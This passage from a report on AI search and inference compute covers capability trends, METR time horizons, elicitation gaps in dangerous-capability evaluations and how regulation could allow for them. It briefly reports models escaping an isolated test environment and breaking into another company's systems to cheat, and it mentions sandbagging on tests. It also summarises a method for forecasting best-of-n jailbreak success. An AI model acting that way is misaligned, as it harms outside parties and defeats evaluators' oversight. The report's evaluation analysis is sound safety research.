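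Nine months is a small jump, and the figure depends on the baseline, because the non-reasoning line includes models released after o1. A line from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which uses only models released before o1, rises 3 points a year and puts o1-mini about two years ahead. Both figures are far below ten years. GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI counts as a non-reasoning model, passed o1-mini's score less than six months later. This fits Christiano's expectation for a crowded field fairly well, although the change in slope matters more than the step.

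None of these analyses can isolate the effect of search. Epoch AI points out that larger inference budgets, heavier reinforcement learning and reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months of one another. The index also scores many models at their highest reasoning settings, so it does not hold inference compute constant. Adding a fixed amount of search to a model should produce a one-time jump, so it cannot explain a steeper trend. That requires something that keeps growing, such as inference budgets or reinforcement learning.

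The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows five submissions and no external tools, which may explain the result. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a break in the trend.

### METR's task lengths

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers time skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, run an agent six times on each task, and fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works.

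*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. These are some of the results in the dataset that Epoch AI used.

| Model | Released | Reasoning model | Horizon, minutes | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | no | 5 | 2–10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Apr 2024 | no | 7 | 3–12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | no | 19 | 9–34 |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | yes | 22 | 12–41 |
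| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | Oct 2024 | no | 30 | 14–59 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | yes | 39 | 18–84 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | yes | 91 | 46–163 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | yes | 137 | 67–271 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | yes | 289 | 109–1,225 |

There is no jump at o1-preview, whose time horizon falls between those of two versions of a model that did no extended reasoning. The big step in 2024 came earlier, between April and June, when the horizon nearly tripled. Even that step may be partly an artefact of the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A modest improvement can therefore move a model's horizon across most of that range, and the best models crossed it in 2024.

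Analysts don't agree on when the trend changed. Epoch AI dates the break in METR's data to October 2024 and puts the speedup at 40%. A post on the forum LessWrong, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, dates it to February or March and notes that several models without built-in chains of thought already fit the faster trend. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives doubling times that suggest a more gradual change: about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had thought a large expansion of reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, and Greenblatt saw no very large jumps along the way.

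The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 on a new set of tasks, compared with 165 on the old one, though the two sets of models differ slightly. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans matters less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

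By 2026 the measure was running out of hard tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. METR considers anything above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. A sudden jump at the current frontier could easily go unnoticed in these data.

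METR also gives agents generous token limits and checks that the limits were high enough, so its trend reflects both better models and larger inference budgets. This makes the trend poor evidence about search, though it is still good evidence that AI progress has been fast.

### How steady progress can look sudden

An evaluator can improve steadily for years before it is worth using. Suppose a model gets 1% of hard problems right, and its evaluator accepts every right answer but also 4% of wrong ones. If that error rate halves each year, the accuracy of the accepted answers goes from 20% to 34%, 50% and 67%. A developer who also has a larger model that is right 60% of the time will ignore search for three years and adopt it in the fourth. To an outsider, search will seem to have suddenly started working, although the evaluator improved at a constant pace and the best available accuracy rose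 only from 60% to 67%.

Higher spending can have the same effect. At the rate Jones measured in Hex, a laboratory that trained with 100 times as much compute as anyone before it would gain about 1,000 Elo points without any new ideas. Spending did grow about that abruptly in the 2010s. AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition network from six years earlier (Carey, 2018, *Interpreting AI compute trends*). A rise like this is temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, another LessWrong post, predicts that METR's trend will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes so large a share of compute that it can't keep growing so much faster than the total.

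Pass-or-fail results don't show progress below or above the pass mark. A Go program rated 200 points below a champion wins a five-game match about 9% of the time, and one rated 200 points above wins about 91% of the time. AlphaGo gained about 600 points in the five months between its matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, so it could have gone from near-certain defeat to near-certain victory without any single large improvement.

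Long tasks are scored in much the same way. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of such tasks. At 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. This helps explain why the agent scaffolds of 2023 were disappointing. AutoGPT and BabyAGI were programs that had GPT-4 write its own list of subtasks and keep working through it. They attracted a lot of attention, but often repeated the same steps or drifted from the goal. On METR's tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of about five minutes even with a scaffold and tools. Similar loops became useful once models made fewer mistakes and could detect the ones they made.

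Companies also choose when to publish. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, but DeepMind didn't announce the win until January 2016. OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on one day in October 2026, and a chart by release date would show all that progress as a vertical line. Even if progress was gradual inside the company, such results still surprise the outsiders who have to prepare for them.

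A real jump in ability should still appear when ability is measured on a continuous scale, compute is held equal, and each version is dated by when its developers built it. Stockfish's change of evaluator comes closest to passing this test, because its developers worked in public and compared the two evaluators on equal hardware. But the design had existed in shogi since 2018, and an attentive chess programmer could have anticipated the change.

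### The cases side by side

The table gathers the main cases covered so far, including the disappointments. "Not measured" means that there is no comparable series of earlier results.

| Case | Prior trend | Size of gain | Time taken | Was search new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon 3.0, one more half-move of lookahead | Not measured | 0.07–0.08 points a game | One version | Yes |
| AlphaGo, 2015 | 30-year climb, slower near the end | About 1,200 Elo over Crazy Stone | One announcement | No, the networks were |
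| Libratus, 2017 | Predecessor lost in 2015 | From losing to winning against professionals | Two years | Partly |
| Stockfish's network, 2020 | 40–60 Elo a year | About 90 Elo | About a month | No, the evaluator was |
| AlphaProof, 2024 | Not measured | Three of five Olympiad problems outside geometry | Not measured | No, the scale of training was |
| o1 models, 2024 | 3–6 index points a year | 5–6 index points | One release | Partly, and learned in training |
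| Agent scaffolds, 2023 | Not measured | Little reliable gain | Months | Partly |
| Llama, from 100 to 10,000 samples, 2024 | Not measured | 0.9 percentage points after selection | Immediate | Yes |
| DeepSeek's tree search | Not measured | None, abandoned | Early attempts | Yes |

The last column doesn't fit well with the usual story that adding search causes sudden gains. In Go and chess, the most famous jumps came from putting better networks into programs that already searched. Where search itself was the new ingredient, the results range from solid gains in backgammon to none at DeepSeek. There is no clear historical case where a strong network was widely used for years without search and adding search then transformed the field. Controlled comparisons in Go and backgammon show that such a leap is possible, since those programs play much worse without search. But their developers had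 search from the start, so they never saw a sudden gain from adding it.

Selection bias makes the record of search look better than it is. People remember AlphaGo because it won. Suppose 50 teams add search to a learned model, five get spectacular results, and the other 45 publish nothing. People would know of five breakthroughs and no failures, even though only one attempt in ten succeeded. The real number of attempts is unknown. DeepSeek's short account of its failed attempts is useful because companies rarely publish their failures.

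A fair test would also count large gains that did not involve search. On the index that Epoch AI published with its first analysis, GPT-4 scored about 7 points above GPT-3.5, which was released a year earlier. This gain came from training and was at least as large as o1's, although the scores of such early models are very uncertain.

The answer also depends much on which systems count as examples. If every system that uses extra inference compute counts, nearly all current language models qualify, and it becomes hard to distinguish the effect of search from general AI progress. Counting only explicit search guided by a learned evaluator leaves fewer cases and excludes most reasoning models, but this definition is more informative, and the evidence for it from games and formal proof is strong.

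The cases are also not independent. AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaProof came from one company and share a method, which ELF OpenGo, Leela and KataGo then copied. Stockfish's network now trains on Leela's evaluations, and Noam Brown moved from poker research to OpenAI. On a generous count, there are five separate lines of work: backgammon, Go and its descendants, the shogi design that Stockfish borrowed, poker, and language models. Search did not produce a large gain in all five. Even if it had, a method that works only 55% of the time would succeed in all five about one time in twenty.

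## How much capability do safety evaluations miss?

Before a new model is released, developers and government institutes often test whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. In these dangerous-capability evaluations, they give the model related tasks, tools and a limited amount of inference compute. If the model would have scored higher with more compute, the people deciding whether to release it are relying on scores that are too low.

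A high score does not in itself make a model dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares causing harm to climbing a ladder. An actor may already have some of the rungs, such as money, expertise and equipment, and an evaluation should measure which of the missing rungs the model supplies. The paper cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 people found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a series of steps.

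### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A safety evaluation can show that a model is able to do a task under the test's conditions, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or only need better tools, better instructions or more time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from a cybersecurity benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo originally solved 5% of one group of tasks. When another team put new software around the same model, it solved 71% in one attempt and 100% in several.

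The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation gets from a model and what a capable user could get. Readers often can't judge how large it might be. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21% of academic articles evaluating reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle rule out misuse by people, if evaluators are better than attackers at bringing out a model's full capabilities. Evaluators have some advantages, since they can test versions without safety training and train a model further on dangerous tasks. But attackers gain the same options if they steal the model's weights or the developer publishes them.

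Risks from a model acting on its own are harder to rule out, because the model might use abilities that nobody tested or deliberately do badly on the test. CSIS describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat.

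No test can prove that a model lacks an ability, but its failures are better evidence of inability if its score levelled off well before the limit.

### What larger budgets revealed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how much of the gap comes from inference compute. In the main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues ran five benchmarks on six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also used earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

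Each run had a limit of 5 to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When a run became too long for the model to read all at once, the model summarised its earlier work and continued. In the main experiment, the model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. A second model ended the run if three answers in a row were essentially the same. Each model made five runs per task in which it learned whether its answers were correct, and five in which it didn't.

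The table shows the average gain when McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from a typical published one to their own limit.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Limit tested (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
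| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The FrontierMath result is imprecise. With only 12 problems, each is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain amounts to about 1.4 problems.

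The increases in budget also differ greatly. HealthBench runs had 625 times the typical budget and gained almost nothing, which is good evidence that longer runs don't help much on that benchmark. TerminalBench runs had only 1.4 times the typical budget. If scores kept improving at the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points on TerminalBench, compared with 12 on FrontierMath and 6 on Humanity's Last Exam. This estimate extrapolates far from a small increase, but all six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the limit.

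AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post about the same research, gives a much larger figure of about 25% for the two software benchmarks, mainly because it starts from a lower budget. Published evaluations allow the equivalent of 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and 0.5 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues start from the top of each range, while the blog post measures the gain from raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

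The blog post's percentages also seem to be relative to the starting score, so a rise from 52% to 65%, which is 13 percentage points, would count as a 25% gain. The post reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, but the study found an average gain of only 12 percentage points on that test, even over a wider range of budgets.

Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and a set of short cybersecurity tasks, they also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found little such trend on the other three benchmarks where they made this comparison. Ruiloba Portilla, using different data, found no consistent change over time in the gain per token. The gap between low-budget and high-budget scores therefore seems to be widening on some kinds of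 task but not all.

### From two hours to fourteen

The gap is especially large in cybersecurity. AISI measures progress there by the length of task that a model can complete, as METR does for software, but it requires an 80% success rate instead of 50%. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with models limited to 2.5 million tokens per task.

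AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the limit makes its results understate what models can do. AISI keeps the limit so that results remain comparable over time. Without it, the newest models solve so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate a meaningful length.

Raising the token limit 20-fold, to 50 million, increased the estimated length of tasks the best models could do from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change because, in May 2026, the longest task in the set was 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more.

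The larger budget also made the trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper. *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, an article on the news site The Decoder, gives a doubling time for task length of 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. Over a year, task length would grow about 24-fold if it doubled every 80 days and about 160-fold if it doubled every 50 days.

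The trend became steeper because a token limit holds back stronger models more. In both AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A limit of 2.5 million tokens makes little difference to a model that can only do ten-minute tasks, but it can stop a better model partway through a ten-hour task.

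AISI's exercise The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. By May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The simulated network has no active defenders, so these results don't show that either model could succeed against a well-defended company.

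AISI's earlier study *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which included this exercise, compared seven models and found that performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the budget, without leveling off. McFadyen and colleagues later found that two of five models did level off on The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one.

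The smooth average hides much sharper changes on individual tasks. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies within a fairly narrow range. If a task takes between 20 and 40 million tokens, an agent limited to 10 million will fail all of a hundred attempts, while one limited to 50 million may usually succeed. For tasks like this, repeating short runs can't show what a longer run would achieve.

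Results from Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, also depend heavily on the token budget. With a limit of two million tokens, the best models it tested succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the work, reports that letting GPT-5.3 Codex retry its failed tasks with 10 million tokens raised its figure from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Some of that increase probably came from the second attempt itself, not from the larger budget.

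### Telling the model whether it is right

In half of the runs in AISI's main experiment, the model received feedback after each submission, and in the other half it received only an acknowledgement. The feedback was a verdict of correct or incorrect on most benchmarks and a score on HealthBench. The table shows how many percentage points the later submissions added to the success rate of the first.

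| Benchmark | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 | 9.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| HealthBench | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| TerminalBench | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| FrontierMath | 7.5 | 5.3 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Going beyond the typical token budget added little on SWE-Bench Pro because most of the gain came within that budget.

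On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and only 2% ended because it ran out of tokens. The models therefore usually had enough tokens left to try something else, but no feedback to show that they needed to.

With feedback, the model can use the benchmark's grader to check answers during its search. The score then measures whether the model can reach the right answer at some point, much like coverage in repeated sampling. Someone with a real expert question has no answer key, so their situation is closer to the condition without feedback.

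Even the 9-point gain without feedback may be more than such a person would get. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

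The study's results for parallel runs also don't show clearly what a user would get. When McFadyen and colleagues divided HealthBench's 10 million tokens among ten separate runs, at least one run reached their pass mark on 78% of tasks, compared with 50% for a single long run. But judging by two stronger models, 17% of the automatic grader's scores were more than 0.2 too high on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because about as many scores were too low. That is true for an average, but the best of ten runs is likely to be one that the grader scored too high, so the true gain is probably smaller.

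Feedback is much more realistic when the task itself shows whether an attempt worked. A programmer can run tests, and an attacker can usually tell whether they have gained access to a system. AISI's use of feedback in its cyber tests was therefore reasonable, although failed attempts against a real target could alert its defenders. In biology, checking an answer can require a laboratory, materials and weeks of work, so results without feedback are a better guide, except for actors who can afford many experiments.

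### What can an attacker afford?

Larger budgets are still cheap in cybersecurity, so a small budget may not be a fair test even if the people most likely to misuse a model have little money. McFadyen and colleagues do consider low-budget results useful for judging what such people could do. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run with a limit of 50 million tokens at around $10, and the maximum at less than $60. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost cap of about $80 for The Last Ones, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time would cost.

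AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Those two success rates could fall on opposite sides of a risk threshold, and token prices are low enough that even an attacker with little money could afford the larger budget.

The objection is stronger for tasks that models rarely complete, because an attacker also pays for the failures. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 a run, a 5% success rate means $200 per success, but a 0.1% rate means $10,000. Noam Brown has discussed attempts that cost $1 million each, which a government could afford but few criminals could. Evaluators can probably get more from a model than amateur attackers can, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators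 can match a state's resources.

Attackers can also spend money on people instead of computation. METR suggests that on most tasks today, returns diminish faster when spending more on an AI agent than when spending more on human work. A well-funded group might therefore use a model for the cheaper parts of a task and hire experts for the rest. An evaluation that runs the model alone would miss that combination.

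A common reply to the objection is that costs fall. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a success that costs $10,000 today would cost $1,000 to $2,000 next year. But much of that decline comes from newer models that reach the same level with fewer tokens, and those models will have their own evaluations. The cost of running an existing model may fall more slowly.

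The reply is strongest for models with published weights, because the developer can't withdraw the weights once the models become cheap to run with large compute budgets. The developer can still add restrictions to a model that runs only on its own computers.

### Little public evidence in biology

No public study appears to have measured dangerous biological capabilities across a wide range of token budgets, as AISI has done for cybersecurity. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Researchers trained gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI was about to publish, to do as well as possible on biology tests, then had it answer each question several times and took a majority vote.

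Sampling more answers and taking the most common one did not improve scores on either of the two tests where it was tried. But this kind of voting is a narrow test of search, because it fails whenever the model's most common answer is wrong. The model also reasoned at its highest setting throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model gains from reasoning for longer. The additional training, however, substantially raised scores on many of the biology tests, partly because it stopped the model from refusing questions.

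*PhageBench* (2026), a benchmark with no dangerous content, tests how well models interpret the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. Most models did better when they reasoned before answering, but Gemini 3 Flash got worse at predicting which bacteria a virus infects. The benchmark only compares answers with and without reasoning, so it can't show whether performance would keep rising with more reasoning.

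Developers' reports give isolated figures. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) mentions results based on five attempts at long virology tasks and on the most common of 32 answers to each multiple-choice question about biological risk. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None gave full details of how the developer had elicited the model's performance in chemical and biological tests.

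The format of a test can also hide differences between models. Reed and colleagues point out that o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to choose one correct option per question. When they had to identify every correct option, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. A test that is too easy could also hide any gain from a larger inference budget. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models now get nearly perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests in this area.

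Results from other subjects can't replace the missing measurements, because larger budgets made almost no difference on medical conversations but helped considerably on expert questions. Several developers share more details of their evaluations with government institutes than they publish, so better unpublished measurements may exist.

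## How can testing and regulation allow for later gains from search?

Testers can measure how a model's score grows with compute and extrapolate that growth to runs too long to do for every model, such as a billion tokens. Regulators can then leave room for the growth when they set limits. It is harder to allow for search methods invented after a model's release, because testers can't try them in advance.

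### Reporting a curve instead of a score

A capability curve plots performance against inference compute. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing such curves, along with the rules for how the model used its compute, and comparing successive models over the same range of compute budgets.

Plotting score against token budget takes hardly more compute than measuring one score at the largest budget. McFadyen and colleagues record how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score, so a run with a limit of 10 million tokens also shows whether 1 million would have been enough to reach that score. This assumes the model doesn't adjust its pace to the limit.

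Testing models with large token budgets costs more, but often not much more. AISI gives models five runs at each of 71 short cybersecurity tasks. With a limit of 50 million tokens, a run costs about $10 on average, so testing one model costs roughly $3,550. Longer tasks can be much more expensive. AISI notes that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch.

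A curve also depends on how the model divides its compute. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, ten parallel attempts did worse than one long attempt until the total budget reached 9 to 10 million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, the ten attempts overtook the single one at about 219,000 tokens. A tester who tried only one way of dividing compute would have understated performance on one of these tests. Newer models gained less from parallel attempts on all five benchmarks in the comparison, so the best division may change as models improve.

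### How large a budget is enough?

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still brings harder tasks within a model's reach. McFadyen and colleagues use a simple measure of whether a curve has levelled off:

growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2.

Growth here means the percentage points gained per tenfold increase in compute, and anything below 1 counts as a plateau. A model that scores 60.0% with 5 million tokens and 60.2% with 10 million has a growth of 0.7, so it has levelled off. If it scored 61.2% with 10 million, its growth would be 4. By this measure, all six models levelled off within the usual budget on HealthBench's medical conversations, but none of the ten models tested on the short cybersecurity tasks had levelled off at 50 million tokens.

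The measure is very sensitive to chance. With five runs on each of 100 tasks, two extra successes in the second half of the budget are enough to count as continued growth. With FrontierMath's 12 problems, one extra success gives growth of 5.5.

The time a task takes a human is another guide to the budget, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI finds that the minimum number of tokens needed grows with human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. If a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens, a 40-hour task would need between 26 million and 80 million. A fair test should allow more, because these figures describe the successful run that used the fewest tokens. AISI's rounded figures suggest an even steeper rise, from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. Human time can therefore help testers reject a budget that is far too small,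 but it isn't precise enough to set the right one.

A plateau also applies only to the method that produced it. Better software around the model might let it use tokens that it currently wastes.

### Predicting rare successes from cheaper runs

AISI lists how to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs as an open question. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method from Anthropic for a related problem, predicting what happens when people make far more attempts than the testers did. For example, after testing only 1,000 prompts, the researchers try to predict how well the most effective of 100,000 will work at getting dangerous information out of a model. An attacker who tries many prompts and keeps whichever works is running a best-of-n search.

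The method has four steps.

1. Estimate p, the probability that a prompt produces the dangerous answer, for every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
4. Solve for the score at a larger n, which gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back into a probability.

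The slope a is negative, so the highest score rises with the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues expect a straight line because the largest values in many kinds of random data follow this pattern.

In practice, when p is written as a power of ten, its exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives the first two rows below. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, and the remaining rows continue that pattern.

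| One prompt in | Has at least this chance of working | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Predicted |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Predicted |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Predicted |

Even the best prompts in the test almost never work, but the method predicts that a million prompts would include one that works about once in 15 tries.

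Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their predictions of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

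The main assumption is that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. Attackers violate this assumption when they learn from their failures or find a new technique, and Jones and colleagues did not test such changes. Their predictions also extended to at most about a thousand times as many prompts as they tested.

The method is also limited for agents because it predicts the effect of making more attempts, but not of making each attempt longer. If every short run fails because it runs out of tokens, there are no small success probabilities to extrapolate from.

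### What could an attacker afford?

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest that testers ask what someone with given resources could get from a model in a given time, instead of looking for the model's absolute limit, which keeps moving.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, already describes some of its thresholds this way. One concerns helping people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, with known chemical and biological weapons. Another concerns new weapons and assumes a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes.

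These two groups call for very different tests. A team that spends $1 million on runs costing $10 each can make 100,000 attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the team can expect about ten successes, while a tester who makes five attempts has a 0.05% chance of seeing one. A tester can afford runs as long as the team's, but not as many of them, so extrapolation is most useful here. The team also has to recognise its successes, which is slow in biology.

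One of Anthropic's two tests for automated AI research is whether models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which its policy defines as within a factor of 5. A system that could do this only with a huge search, at 20 times the cost, would not count. But if costs fell 5- to 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for AI capabilities in general, the same ability would come within the limit in 7 to 10 months. The other test, a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly caused, has no cost limit.

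### Margins and retests

A developer can also act before a model reaches a threshold. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for stronger ones.

A capability curve can help determine how wide the safety margin should be. If a score rises 6 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and attackers may soon use 100 times the tested budget, the margin should be at least 12 points. Each test needs its own margin because the gains vary so much. But wide margins lead developers to restrict models that would have been safe without restrictions.

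No safety margin covers everything that people might add to a model. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training compute would have. A government with classified data might achieve gains that no outside tester could anticipate.

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold, and explains that it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one. This lets the company adopt better tests as they appear, but it also means outsiders can't tell from the thresholds whether a margin allows for ten times as much inference compute or a thousand times.

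Developers can account for methods that appear after release by retesting their models. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers watch public leaderboards, code repositories and research papers, and test released models again when someone finds a better way to use them. Anthropic plans to keep checking for ways around its safeguards, using bug bounties, in-house attacks and threat intelligence. Those checks are valuable, but they don't test whether a new search method has made the model more capable.

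Testing only the newest model isn't enough, because AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

### Can anyone hold a company to its framework?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve such frameworks, including Anthropic's policy, against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, and they cover written commitments, so a company's actual testing may be better or worse.

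Stelling and colleagues found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often qualify the most important promises. This matters more now that the frameworks have legal force. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for a large developer that violates its own framework. A violation is much easier to prove if the developer promised to test at 50 million tokens than if it promised appropriate testing.

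Brown proposes in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that the frameworks take realistic high-compute use into account. The European Union has partly done this. Developers of the most advanced models can sign its code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the code requires them to account for inference compute.

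### Search and legal limits on training compute

A developer can estimate training compute before anyone tests the model, so lawmakers use it to decide which models need closer attention. The EU AI Act applies extra requirements to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ and also considers the company's revenue.

*The Inference Gap* describes how a developer could train a model below such a threshold and then use inference compute to reach frontier performance. Ord made the same argument in a February 2025 essay for Forethought, with a rule of thumb:

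log₁₀(effective training compute) = log₁₀(training compute) + 0.7 × log₁₀(increase in inference compute).

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times as much inference compute is equivalent to one trained with 10^26.8 operations, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. By the same rule, the model would need 27 times as much inference compute to match one trained at the European threshold, and about 720 times as much to match one at the Californian threshold.

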